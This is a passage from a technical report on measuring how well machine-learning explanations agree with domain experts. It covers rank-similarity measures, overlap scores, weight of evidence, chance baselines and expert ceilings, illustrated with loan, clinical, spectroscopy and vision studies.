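WS = 1 − Σ 2^(−x) · |x − y| / max(|1 − x|, |n − x|)

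Here x is a feature's rank in a reference list, y is its rank in the other list and n is the number of features. The fraction is the distance the feature moved divided by the furthest it could have moved. With the factor 2^(−x), a full move lowers the score by 1/2 for the feature ranked first, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on. Identical rankings score 1. Swapping the top two of five features gives 0.79, and swapping the bottom two gives 0.97.

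WS suits rankings in which the top places matter most, but the result depends on whose ranking is the reference. The table shows how much each feature subtracts from 1.

| Feature | Officer as reference | Model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.438 | 0.044 |
| Income | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| Late payments | 0 | 0 |
| Years in job | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| Postcode flag | 0.023 | 0.250 |
| WS | 0.45 | 0.57 |

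Debt, whose flip rate we already know to be misleading, accounts for almost 80% of the loss when the officer is the reference. More than half comes from the postcode flag when the model is the reference instead. Anyone who reports WS should therefore name the reference, and can easily give both values.

Neither value differs much from chance. Sałabun and Urbaniak calculated WS for every possible order of five items and found a mean of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.19. They call values from about 0.35 to 0.69 "medium" similarity, but they derived this range from the values that random orders typically produce. We would therefore expect a medium WS even from a model whose ranking was unrelated to the expert's.

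The same caution applies to comparisons between methods. Alfeo and colleagues used WS to compare BoCSoR with four other importance measures on five datasets. They got scores from 0.59 to 0.99 and concluded that BoCSoR's rankings were fairly reliable. Most of the scores support this, but 0.59 is only a little above the random average.

WS is especially unsuited to must-not-matter features, which experts tend to rank last. The postcode flag decides the applications of A and C, yet this violation subtracts only 0.02 from WS when the officer's ranking is the reference. With five features, the term for the last one can subtract at most 1/32. In one example from Sałabun and Urbaniak, the reference list's last item moves to first place and the others keep their order, but WS is still 0.68, well above the average for random rankings. A model that relied on postcode more than anything else could get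 that score, so must-not-matter features need a separate test.

### Importance levels and the tissue-paper study

Experts who sort features into levels, such as high, medium and low, don't provide a full ranking. To compare their ratings with the model's ranking, level accuracy converts that ranking into levels of the same sizes as the experts'. If the experts rated three features high and four medium, the model's top three features count as high, the next four as medium, and the rest as low. Level accuracy is the share of features whose level matches the experts' rating.

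Alfeo and colleagues used this measure on data from more than 650 tests of different papers and machine settings at Koerber Tissue, which makes machines for producing tissue paper. One neural network predicted whether the finished product would have low, medium or high bulk, and another did the same for resistance. Process experts and data analysts met to agree on how informative each feature should be, rating 15 features for bulk and 17 for resistance. They gave high ratings for both to product type, the number of layers and whether the raw paper was structured. They rated the strength of the raw paper low for bulk and medium for resistance.

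The researchers then ranked the features with SHAP and with BoCSoR, which restores a counterfactual's original values one at a time. On bulk, BoCSoR matched the experts better than SHAP for two of the three classes and worse for the third. Both methods matched the experts slightly less well on resistance. BoCSoR matched the experts better than SHAP in most of the settings tested.

The paper compares the two methods with each other but not with chance agreement, which we can compute from the experts' ratings. For bulk, the experts rated three features high, six medium and six low, so a random ranking would put a feature in the right level with probability (3/15)² + (6/15)² + (6/15)², or 36%. For resistance, with three high, six medium and eight low, the probability is 38%. These baselines are slightly above the 33% that three equally likely levels would give, and they would make an accuracy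 of 50% less impressive than it sounds.

Level accuracy also ignores the size of a mistake, so rating a high feature low counts the same as rating it medium. Because the number of features in each level is fixed, misplacing one feature means misplacing at least one other, so the best imperfect result for bulk is 13 out of 15.

This study has no expert ceiling because the experts gave a single joint answer. If two of them working alone would have matched on only 60% of the features, a method that reached 60% would have done as well as could be expected. The experts also rated features for recognizing bulk in general, while the methods ranked them separately for each class. If the network used different features for different classes, even a perfect method couldn't match the experts' single set of levels for all three.

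BoCSoR matched the experts' levels better, but this does not show that it describes the network more faithfully. Those levels, which Alfeo and colleagues call the "ground truth", describe paper production, not what the network learned. Alfeo and colleagues suggest that the methods matched the experts less well on resistance partly because the network was worse at predicting it (its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.71 for resistance and 0.82 for bulk). If a poor network relies on the wrong features, a faithful explanation ought to disagree with the experts. Determining which method describes the networks better would require fidelity tests on the networks.

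### Overlap of marked regions

When experts have marked passages of text or regions of an image, the analyst compares those areas with the ones the explanation selects. Most explanation methods score every pixel or word, so the analyst first applies a cut-off, such as keeping the highest-scoring 30%. Two common measures are intersection over union (IoU), which divides the shared area by the total area marked by the experts or the explanation, and the Dice coefficient, which divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas.

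Suppose a radiologist marks 20 squares of a grid. One method highlights 10 squares, all inside the marked area, and another highlights 40, including the whole marked area. Both have an IoU of 0.50 and a Dice coefficient of 0.67, although the first misses half of the marked area and the second highlights twice as many squares as the radiologist marked. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* therefore reports two more figures, the share of the marked area that the explanation covers and the share of the explanation that lies inside the marked area. These are 0.5 and 1 for the first method, and 1 and 0.5 for the second.

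*MedicalPatchNet*, a paper about a chest X-ray classifier, uses an even simpler measure, the hit rate, which is the proportion of cases in which the highest-scoring point falls inside the area an expert marked. It needs no cut-off, but it ignores the rest of the map. The choice of area to score can leave out just as much of the explanation. The study of heart recordings calculates overlap only within the channels the expert marked, so that blank channels don't distort the result. As a result, an explanation isn't penalized for highlighting a channel the expert considered irrelevant.

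As with rankings, agreement between experts sets the ceiling. *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data*, averages the IoU over pairs of radiologists who marked the same X-ray. The average was about 0.92 for boxes around the heart and lungs, so an explanation that scored 0.80 on such boxes would agree with a radiologist less than a second radiologist would.

Chance agreement is harder to work out for regions than for lists. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) examines two neural networks that use ultrasound videos to estimate what fraction of its blood the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Han and Kim estimated chance by scoring random maps in the same way as the real ones. Researchers usually use the ventricle's share of the image instead, which assumes that a useless explanation would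 spread its highlights evenly, but networks produce maps with a structure of their own. The chance level calculated from the random maps was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles take up less of the image.

The two networks' overlap with the ventricle was 3.55 and 4.20 times chance, a difference of 18%. Han and Kim then replaced the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan and compared the effect with that of replacing another region of the same size. Replacing the ventricle changed the prediction six times as much as replacing the other region in the network with the higher overlap, but only twice as much in the network with the lower overlap. For 62% of the cases in the lower-overlap network, replacing either the ventricle or the area highlighted by the explanation made no meaningful difference to the prediction. The overlap scores ranked the networks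 correctly but greatly understated the difference between them.

Han and Kim point out that overlap compares an explanation with an annotation, without testing the model itself. Only a test that changes the input can establish whether the model uses the marked region, and the result depends on how the test is designed. When they replaced the ventricle in just the two frames that experts had traced, the effect was no larger than for the other region, because 30 other frames still showed the ventricle.

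### Checking expectations one at a time

The measures described so far combine many answers into one score. When there are only a few expectations, it is often better to check each one against the model and count how many match.

To compare directions, the analyst records whether changing a feature moved decisions in the expected direction, the opposite direction or not at all. In the loan model, higher income, lower debt and fewer late payments all turn some refusals into approvals, as the officer expected. The officer also expected years in job to help, but it has no effect, and expected the postcode flag to have no effect, but it does have one. Three of the five expectations therefore match the model. Random guessing among "raises", "lowers" and "no effect" would get at least three right 21% of the time.

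An average can hide opposite effects. If a longer time in the job helped young applicants and hurt old ones, the two might cancel out, and the feature would seem not to matter. The analyst should therefore count changes in each direction separately.

A threshold expectation has to refer to a particular case, because the income needed for approval varies between applicants. It is 50 for A, 35 for B, 42 for C and 34 for D. Suppose the officer estimated beforehand that A would need between 43 and 48, with a best guess of 45. The model's threshold of 50 is outside that range and 5 above the best guess. Over many cases, the analyst can report how often the model's threshold falls inside the officer's range and how far it typically is from the best guess. The report should also include the width of the ranges, because an officer who always answered "between 20 and 100" would nearly always be right.

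These checks suit expectations that experts write as directions, thresholds or counterfactuals. But they weight every expectation equally, so if an expert records ten obvious ones, passes on those can hide a failure on an important one.

### Weight of evidence

Explanation methods that use random sampling can select different features each time. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, treat the expert's list as a hypothesis and ask how strongly repeated runs support it. The measure suits an unordered list of the features that should matter for a case:

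weight of evidence = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

Here p is the share of runs that select exactly the features in the hypothesis, and q is the probability given to the hypothesis before the runs. Conti and colleagues treat every combination of relevant and irrelevant features as equally likely, so q = 1/2^m for a hypothesis that names m features. A positive result means the hypothesis has more support after the runs than before them.

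Suppose an expert names three of five features, and 40 out of 50 runs select exactly those three. Then p, the share of runs that match, is 0.8 and its odds are 4, while q is 1/8 and its odds are 1/7. The weight of evidence is ln 4 + ln 7, or about 3.33. With 49 matches it would be 5.84, and with 50 it would be infinite. Because a single run can change the weight of evidence this much, the number of matches should always appear beside it.

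The starting probability of 1/8 differs from the probability of a match by chance. It covers every combination in which the three named features are relevant, whether or not the other two are, but a run counts as a match only if it selects exactly those three. A random choice of three features out of five does so with probability 1/10. With 20 features, that probability falls to 1/1140, while q stays at 1/8. An explanation method that matched the expert in 5% of runs would then match 57 times as often as random choice, yet its weight of evidence would be about −1.0. Conti and colleagues allow other starting probabilities, and for top-k lists the chance of an exact match seems the better choice.

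The measure was tested on a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The hypothesis, based on historical accounts, was that sex and ticket class mattered most. Across 50 passengers, LIME's score was infinite for 27 and positive but finite for the other 23. SHAP produced the same explanation in every run, so its score could only be positive or negative infinity. It was positive for 23 passengers and negative for 27.

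LIME clearly agreed better with the historians, but that doesn't make SHAP wrong about the 27 passengers. Age may have determined the model's predictions for some of them, even if sex and class mattered most overall. Conti and colleagues see the result as a way to find cases where a general expectation doesn't hold.

In a second experiment, they generated data with three informative features and seven redundant ones, made by mixing the informative features and adding noise. This let them compare LIME's explanations with the truth about the data and with the model's ranking of its features. With little noise, LIME's explanations agreed much more with the model's ranking than with the truth, because the model relied heavily on the redundant features. With a lot of noise, the redundant features became useless, so the model relied on the informative ones and the two agreement scores converged.

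At moderate noise levels, LIME's explanations matched the truth more closely than they matched the model they were supposed to explain. The gap shrank when the researchers focused LIME on inputs closer to the case being explained, which suggests that its explanations had covered too wide an area around that case. An expert who knew the three informative features would have approved of LIME's explanations partly because they misdescribed the model.

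The measure's main drawback is that it requires an exact match. The loan flip rates are the same on every run, and the model's top three features differ from the officer's by one, so the weight of evidence is minus infinity despite an overlap of 2/3. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too strict and suggest counting partial matches. More runs also measure only the explanation method's consistency, not whether it describes the model correctly.

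### Reporting a result

An agreement score needs to be compared with the agreement expected by chance and with the agreement among experts, which serves as a ceiling. The next table makes these comparisons for the loan model, using all three officers who ranked the features. The left column shows the model's average agreement with the officers, and the right column shows the officers' average agreement with one another.

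| Measure | Model and officers | Chance | Officers with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 overlap | 0.67 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Spearman's correlation | −0.05 | 0 | 0.73 |
| WS, with an officer as reference | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

On all three measures, the model scores close to chance and well below the officers. An overlap of 0.67 or a WS of 0.53 would be hard to interpret without the other two columns. When there is no formula for the chance score, the analyst can estimate it by shuffling the model's ranking many times and scoring each shuffled ranking the same way.

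Some of the uncertainty in measured agreement comes from the explanation method. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a credit applicant whom a model confidently classified as a bad risk. One run of SHAP gave credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. Another run, on the same model and applicant, gave savings, checking account status and credit history. A loan officer who had named the second set would have had an overlap of 0 with the first run and 1 with the second. On a larger credit dataset, with one type of neural network, two runs for the same applicant ranked different features first 43% of the time. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the results of repeated runs as a distribution.

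They also warn against choosing a method just because its results are stable. Summarizing SHAP's comparison data into a few clusters made repeated runs much more alike, but the top three features then often differed from those SHAP found with the full data.

The flip rates have no random element, but they depend on the analyst's choices. Here are the results for the first officer using four feature-ranking methods from earlier in the report.

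| How the analyst ranked the features | Top-3 overlap | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Copying in R's values, all four applicants | 2/3 | −0.15 |
| Copying in R's values, only where they differ | 2/3 | −0.46 |
| Copying in values from the applicant with an income of 34 and a debt of 4 | 2/3 | 0.16 |
| Restoring original values on the way to R | 2/3 | 0.20 |

The correlation changes sign, so no single value is reliable enough to draw conclusions from. The overlap never changes, and the postcode flag is in the model's top three every time. With more applicants, the analyst could also repeat the calculation on random samples of them and report the range that contains 95% of the scores.

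Violations should be listed separately and never averaged into a score. For each must-not-matter feature, the analyst changes that feature alone in every available case and counts the decisions that change. Switching off the postcode flag turns refusal into approval for A and C, the only two applicants who have it, and switching it on changes nothing for B, D or R. The analyst should identify A and C and report that the decision changed for two of the two flagged applicants and two of all five. The number of cases matters even when the analyst finds no violations. With none in 300 randomly chosen cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

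## What comparisons with experts have found

Researchers have compared explanations with human answers in image recognition, software, medicine and chemistry. Some tested counterfactuals and others tested attributions, and few reported both the agreement expected by chance and the ceiling set by agreement among experts. Comparing 90% agreement in one study with 50% in another is therefore risky. Comparisons within a study are more useful because they show how agreement changes with the model, the explanation method or the measure.

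### Counterfactuals that people make themselves

The most direct way to test counterfactuals is to ask people for their own. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, did this with a neural network that reads handwritten digits. They showed 42 computer science students 50 digits that the network had misread, along with the network's answer and the correct one. The students used a drawing tool to change each image so that the network would label it correctly. Four algorithms also produced counterfactuals for the same images, including one that uses the smallest-change method of Wachter and colleagues.

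The students changed the images much more than three of the algorithms did. The fourth algorithm redraws the whole image, and its changes were at least as large as the students'. Delaney and colleagues had told half of the students to make the smallest possible changes. These students changed the images less than the others did, but still more than the algorithms designed to make small changes. The network's average confidence in the new answer was also higher for the students' images, at 0.94, than for the algorithms' images, at between 0.33 and 0.66.

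In a pilot with 30 quick sketches, five people tended to add meaningful parts, such as rotor blades on a helicopter that a network had mistaken for a mushroom. The algorithms instead made barely visible changes to a few pixels.

Delaney and colleagues conclude that people edit towards a typical example of the correct class instead of looking for the smallest change. The design of the experiment may partly explain this. The students couldn't run the network from the drawing tool, so they couldn't find out how small a change would be enough, and a clearly drawn digit was the safest choice.

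The researchers also averaged all the students' drawings of an image before comparing them with the algorithms' versions. Averaging can't exaggerate the size of the changes, because the averaged drawing is never further from the original than the individual drawings are on average. But it could make the averaged drawing look more typical of its class than any one student's drawing. Even so, two of the algorithms did better than the students on one measure of how well the digits fit the original data.

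We would also expect a loan officer to make larger changes than the algorithm. If the analyst asks for a version of A's application that deserves approval, the officer might raise A's income to 60 and clear the late payment, although an income of 50 would be enough for the model to approve it. The two versions don't conflict, because the model approves both. So the analyst should run the officer's version on the model instead of measuring how far it is from the algorithm's.

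In *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, Cito, Murali and colleagues (2021) compared counterfactuals with reasons that experts had already written down. They studied models that screen proposed changes to software at Facebook. Their algorithm replaces a few tokens (the words and symbols of the code) with plausible alternatives until the prediction flips. The experts' reasons were available for a model that predicts whether a code change could spread untrusted data through a program. Two of the researchers compared these reasons with the tokens in the counterfactuals and counted an overlap of at least 50% as a match. For 10 of 11 code changes, at least one of the algorithm's top five explanations matched.

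This result is less impressive than it looks. The researchers began with 30 code changes but kept only the 11 for which the algorithm found a counterfactual of at most five tokens, so it produced a matching explanation for a third of the original sample. Allowing five attempts per case also makes a match much more likely. If each explanation had an independent 30% chance of matching, at least one of the five would match 83% of the time.

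Cito and colleagues also tested an older method that deletes tokens instead of replacing them. The new method won or tied in 10 of the 11 cases, and the older one did in 2. But when both matched the experts, the shorter explanation won, so these figures don't show how much better the new method matched the experts.

Three Facebook employees then used counterfactuals from two other models to judge whether each of 30 warnings was correct, and they judged 26 of them correctly. A counterfactual that made no sense was their strongest reason to distrust a warning. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so we can't tell how much the counterfactuals helped.

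### Automatic scores and human ratings of counterfactuals

Asking people takes time, so researchers often judge counterfactuals by automatic scores, such as how few features change (sparsity) or how small the changes are (proximity). In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven of these scores track human judgments. They recruited 167 people online to rate 85 counterfactuals from models that classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, estimate obesity levels and predict heart disease. About 24 people rated each counterfactual on five qualities, including plausibility and satisfaction, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a combined rating.

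Across all three datasets, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating. This score measures how much closer a counterfactual is to its new class than to any other class. Its correlation was 0.307, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six scores had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1.

The relationships also differed between datasets. For mushrooms, several scores correlated negatively with the ratings, between −0.38 and −0.64, and Liedeker and colleagues infer that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, other scores correlated positively, between 0.37 and 0.52, which they interpret as a preference for more comprehensive explanations. They found no significant correlations for heart disease.

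These interpretations may be backwards, because the questionnaire coded "definitely yes" as 1 and "definitely no" as 4, and the paper doesn't mention reversing the scale. If the researchers didn't reverse it, people who rated mushroom counterfactuals preferred more and larger changes. Either way, no score tracked the ratings in all three datasets.

Combining the scores didn't help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with several types of statistical model, and the predictions were on average worse than guessing the mean rating. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, they could reliably detect only strong relationships, but a score would need a strong relationship with human judgments to stand in for them.

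People's ratings of individual qualities predict their satisfaction much better. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analyzed 206 people's ratings of 30 counterfactuals. The best predictors were feasibility (whether someone could make the change) and trust that the change would bring about the desired outcome. The other five ratings alone explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction. The same people rated the qualities and their satisfaction, so those who liked an explanation overall could have rated it higher on everything.

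Domnich and colleagues also found different rating patterns among people with medical backgrounds or experience in machine learning, so ratings from the general public may be a poor substitute for those of experts. Satisfaction with an explanation also differs from agreement about which inputs should matter. Applicant A might prefer to know what income would secure the loan, while the officer needs to know about the postcode flag.

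### Attributions in hospitals

Two clinical studies compared attributions with what hospital staff expected. In a study of children's hospital readmissions, Brankovic and colleagues compared the administrators' predictors with the top-five lists from SHAP and two other methods. Deep Taylor decomposition, which traces a neural network's output back to its inputs, matched three of the administrators' predictors by name (previous inpatient stays, emergency visits and age). The coefficients of a logistic regression matched only one, which surprised the researchers because doctors trust regression more than other models.

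These two lists describe different models, since the coefficients belong to the regression and Deep Taylor decomposition works on neural networks. The lists could therefore differ because the models learned different things, not because one method explains its model better.

The same study covered models that predict when adult patients will deteriorate. Deep Taylor decomposition ranked the patient's level of consciousness first, while SHAP and the regression left it out of their top five and ranked length of stay first. Brankovic and colleagues judged all three lists clinically reasonable but inconsistent with one another. A doctor who saw only one list might have approved of it without realizing how much it depended on the choice of model and method.

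Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation*, used data from 1,534 stroke patients at a Japanese hospital to predict who would have a significant disability when they went home. The model had an AUC of 0.788, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clinicians expected most of the top features in SHAP's ranking, such as a standard score of stroke severity and D-dimer, a sign of recent blood clots. But the ratio of albumin to globulin, two types of blood protein, unexpectedly ranked sixth (a later passage in the paper puts it eighth). In the model, a ratio above 1.5 lowered the odds of a poor outcome by about 26%.

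Nohara and colleagues looked for an explanation in earlier research, which suggested that albumin protects the brain, but the albumin level was a separate feature and had little importance. The ratio's SHAP values varied most closely with those of D-dimer, and most patients with a high ratio had low D-dimer. The ratio may therefore be partly a proxy for clotting, but the researchers left the mechanism open. The paper doesn't report how many clinicians they consulted or whether the clinicians named their predictors before seeing the ranking, so other doctors might have been less surprised.

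Grouping the features also affected the ranking. The model used ten items about the patient's ability to perform daily activities, and SHAP divided the importance among them. Together they ranked second, with about the same importance as stroke severity. A clinician who expected independence in daily life to be a leading predictor would agree much more with the grouped ranking.

### Plausible zones in spectroscopy

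Agreement can also depend on the attribution method, even for the same model. Ribeiro, Melquiades and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Model Explainer*, tested this with spectra, which record how much radiation a sample gives off at each energy. Chemical elements produce peaks at known energies, so experts can specify which zones of a spectrum could plausibly help with a task, such as separating fertile from infertile soil, and which contain only background. The researchers trained three classifiers (a linear model, a support vector machine and a small neural network) on each of eight datasets, which included samples of banknotes, milk and soil.

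The researchers' own attribution method, SMX, replaces a whole zone of the spectrum with typical values and measures how much the model's output changes. SHAP scores every point on the spectrum, and the researchers then grouped these scores into zones. They measured agreement as the share of each method's top zones that experts considered plausible. To measure faithfulness, they set the top zones to zero and recorded how much the model's output changed. The table gives the median difference between SHAP and SMX over the eight datasets. Positive numbers favor SHAP.

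| Classifier | Agreement with plausible zones | Faithfulness to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.000 (p = 0.500) | −0.039 (p = 0.057) |
| Support vector machine | −0.420 (p = 0.046) | −0.079 (p = 0.195) |
| Neural network | −0.421 (p = 0.016) | 0.102 (p = 0.009) |

For the neural network, SMX agreed with the experts more than SHAP did, but it described the model less faithfully.

But the evidence for both differences is weak. Ribeiro and colleagues made seven comparisons of each kind, including some with two other methods, and a standard correction for seven tests would require a p-value below about 0.007. They also acknowledge that SMX has a built-in advantage in agreement, because it can only choose among zones that experts have defined.

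Two of the eight neural networks had learned almost nothing useful. One classified 44% of its soil samples correctly, when always choosing the more common class would have been right about 70% of the time. The other classified 50% of its sediment samples correctly, the same as guessing. Explanations of such models tended not to distinguish background noise from real signals, whichever method produced them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore recommend checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its explanations.

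### Do more accurate image models look where people look?

If a very inaccurate model agrees poorly with experts, agreement might keep rising as models become more accurate. Researchers can test this better with image models, because they can compare hundreds of them on the same pictures.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compares model attributions with human maps from ClickMe, a game in which people highlight the parts of a picture that they think identify an object. The attributions score each pixel by how strongly a small change to it affects the model's decision. As models became more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, their agreement with the human maps first rose and then fell. The network that agreed most had been trained to resist deliberately misleading images, and it captured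 about half of the variation in the human maps. The most accurate models relied more on other features, such as background textures.

The rise is consistent with the spectroscopy results and with the tissue-paper study, where the less accurate network's explanations matched the experts slightly less well. There is no reason to expect a model that has learned little to rely on the features experts use. A model that already performs well can become more accurate by finding patterns that people don't use. An analyst therefore can't substitute agreement for accuracy testing, or take a highly accurate model's disagreement with experts as a sign that it is failing.

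Accuracy and agreement can also improve together if training rewards both. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes models trained to match the human maps while learning to classify. In one vision transformer, agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the level people reach with one another, and accuracy improved by 4%. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) reports a similar experiment using records of where people looked. The trained model matched human gaze better than before on every image. It also did better than a control model trained on the same gaze records paired with the wrong images, so the improvement depended on what the pictures showed. But after such training, agreement is weaker evidence about the model's reasons, because the model was trained to agree.

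Results conflict for models that examine an image in a series of glimpses. *EVA* (2026) describes an "alignment tax" in these models, where better image features improve accuracy but reduce the need to look around, so the model's path over the image becomes less like a person's. But *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (2025) presents a model that was trained only to recognize ImageNet objects, yet the regions it chose were at least as typical of human gaze as an average observer's.

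That comparison used random locations as the bottom of its scale, which is an easy baseline to beat. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) notes that people look near the middle of almost any picture, so a map marking only the center would beat random locations without using the image. The paper corrects for this by comparing where people looked in each image with where people looked in other images.

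Even models trained on the same data can differ widely in how closely their attention matches people's. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) trained four models to write captions and compared the models' attention weights with the gaze of 49 people on 200 images. Attention weights control how much each part of an image contributes to the next word. They come from inside the model, so they are neither counterfactuals nor attributions computed from its output. Agreement depended mostly on the decoder, the part of the model that writes the caption. Models with an LSTM decoder, an older type, reached 81% to 89% of the average agreement between two people, while those with a Transformer decoder reached 47% to 74%.

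The percentages are high partly because the ceiling, the average correlation between two people's gaze maps, is only 0.25 to 0.27, depending on the task. The LSTM models also spread their attention widely and changed it less between two captioning tasks than people did. Some of their agreement with people could therefore come from general tendencies, such as focusing near the middle of the image, that have little to do with the task.

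The choice of measure can matter just as much. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared attributions for three types of image model with eye-tracking data on birds, chest X-rays and faces. One type, Vision Mamba, matched human gaze well on X-rays. On everyday images, its attributions overlapped almost perfectly with human gaze on one measure but barely correlated with it. Each type of model had its own attribution methods, so the study can't separate the effect of the model from that of the attribution method.

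### Differences between fields

Scores vary between fields partly because experts in some fields agree with one another more than experts in others. Radiologists who mark the heart and lungs on an X-ray agree closely, while the Belém specialists hardly agreed on which crimes are related to homicide. A score that would be poor for an outline of the heart could therefore be the best anyone can expect for a ranking of the causes of homicide.

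The people also differ in what they know and what researchers ask them to do. In the datasets Stefani and colleagues used, the gaze data for birds came from 25 people with no knowledge of ornithology, who had to tell similar species apart. The X-ray data came from one radiologist, which makes it impossible to calculate an expert ceiling, and the face data came from 20 people who simply looked at the pictures. Stefani and colleagues warn that the gaze maps can be compared within a dataset but not between datasets.

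The study by Liedeker and colleagues gives clearer evidence that the subject area matters. Each participant answered the same questions about counterfactuals from all three datasets, and the same algorithm produced them all, yet the relationship between automatic scores and human ratings changed with the dataset. Subject area may not fully explain this change, because the obesity model chose among seven classes and the other two models chose between two. A bank that wants to know how much agreement to expect from its loan model should therefore ask several of its own loan officers instead of using a figure from another field.

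## Finding out whether the explanation, the model or the expert is wrong

When a model scores below the level at which a bank's own officers agree with each other, the model, the explanation or the officers could be wrong. *Towards Human Cognition Level-based Experiment Design for Counterfactual Explanations (XAI)* (Suffian, Khan and Bogliolo, 2022) proposes showing each counterfactual explanation to a novice and a domain expert. It calls the explanation "invalid" if only the expert rejects it and "false" if both do. The paper accepts that a biased or inaccurate model may cause a rejection, but its remedy is to revise the explanation or the method that produced it. If the loan officer rejected the true rule about applicant A's postcode, revising the explanation would only hide the violation.

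### The order of the tests

It is better to look for the cause of each conflict with a series of tests.

| Question | Test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule survive direct changes to the input? | Change the feature in fresh cases and run the model | An explanation that misdescribes the model |
| Does the pattern hold in new data? | Calculate the outcome rate for the same group of cases in another place or time | A shortcut, or a pattern that arose by chance |
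| Does the feature mean what its name suggests? | Find out how staff recorded it, how they filled gaps, what else it predicts and whose decisions affected it | A miscoded feature, a proxy, or the effect of earlier human decisions |
| Did the expert and the model answer the same question? | Ask the expert to restate the question, then compare it with the outcome the model predicts | A misunderstanding |
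| Does outcome data support the expert? | Compare outcomes for cases that differ in the disputed feature but are otherwise similar | An error by the expert or the model |

The direct test applies the fidelity check to the one rule in dispute. It comes first because the other tests are pointless if the rule fails it. If the explanation method uses random sampling, the analyst should also check whether it gives consistent results across runs. The weight of evidence can measure this if the analyst replaces the expert's list with the features selected by averaging all the runs. Conti and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this version of the score grows without limit as the variation between runs shrinks. A low score means the expert may have objected to an unusual run.

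For a must-not-matter feature, the direct test is enough to establish a violation. The other tests may explain why the model uses the feature, but they can't make its use acceptable. For other features, the analyst should usually keep testing after finding one cause, because a conflict can have several. Asking the experts what they understood takes so little effort that it can come earlier if they are available.

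### Rating 126 rules about intensive-care patients

*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) shows how much researchers can learn from a few disputed rules. The study used 24,508 cases from a Boston hospital, recorded between 2001 and 2008, to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Each case had 17 features, such as age, heart rate and blood pressure.

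An algorithm called RuleFit produced the rules. It first trained a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It then turned the paths through the trees into rules that are either true or false of a patient, such as "over 75, with a systolic blood pressure below 80 and a coma score below 10". Finally, it fitted a regression that predicts death from the rules, with a penalty that set the weights of all but 126 of about 2,000 rules to zero. On patients held out of training, the model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for patients who died and patients who survived) of 74.4%, compared with 67.3% for a random forest.

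Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco then rated the 126 rules online. For each rule, they saw the typical values and ranges for the patients it covered and for the whole sample, but not how many had died. They judged on a five-point scale how much belonging to the group covered by the rule would raise or lower a patient's risk. This took 41 minutes on average, whereas reviewing thousands of individual patients would have been impractical.

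Gennatas and colleagues ranked the rules from lowest to highest risk, once by the group's actual death rate and once by the clinicians' average rating. The disagreement is the difference between the two ranks:

ΔRank = rank by death rate − rank by clinicians' rating

For example, a rule that ranked 40th by death rate and 89th by the clinicians' rating would have a ΔRank of −49, meaning the clinicians thought the group was in more danger than it was. (The paper also gives the formula with the ranks reversed, but its results follow this version.) The two rankings broadly agreed. When the researchers divided the rules into five groups by the clinicians' ratings, the average death rate rose from each group to the next.

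These rules describe groups of patients, so they are not counterfactuals. Patients over 80 may differ from younger patients in many ways that a rule about them doesn't mention, and the rule doesn't predict how the model's output would change if an analyst altered one patient's age from 81 to 60.

ΔRank also compares the clinicians with the recorded deaths, not with the model's predictions. A rule's weight in the model can differ from what the death rate among its patients suggests, because other rules cover many of the same patients. The method therefore finds conflicts between expert belief and the training data. These can help diagnose the model's errors, since a model trained on faulty records will probably reproduce their faults. The clinicians worked at a different hospital from the one that supplied the data, so they were less likely to share its local habits.

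### What the largest disagreements exposed

Gennatas and colleagues examined the 12 rules with the most extreme disagreements, six in each direction.

| Patients covered | Number of rules | Clinicians' estimate of risk | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low coma score, fast heart rate | 1 | Too high for the data | Miscoded coma score |
| Low coma score, slower heart rate | 3 | Too high for the data | Not established, though the same miscoding may contribute |
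| Old, but otherwise in fair condition | 2 | Too high for the data | Clinicians overestimated the effect of age |
| High urea or bilirubin in the blood | 4 | Too low for the data | Clinicians underestimated these signs |
| High oxygen ratio | 2 | Too low for the data | Breathing tubes, which the data didn't record, and filled-in values |

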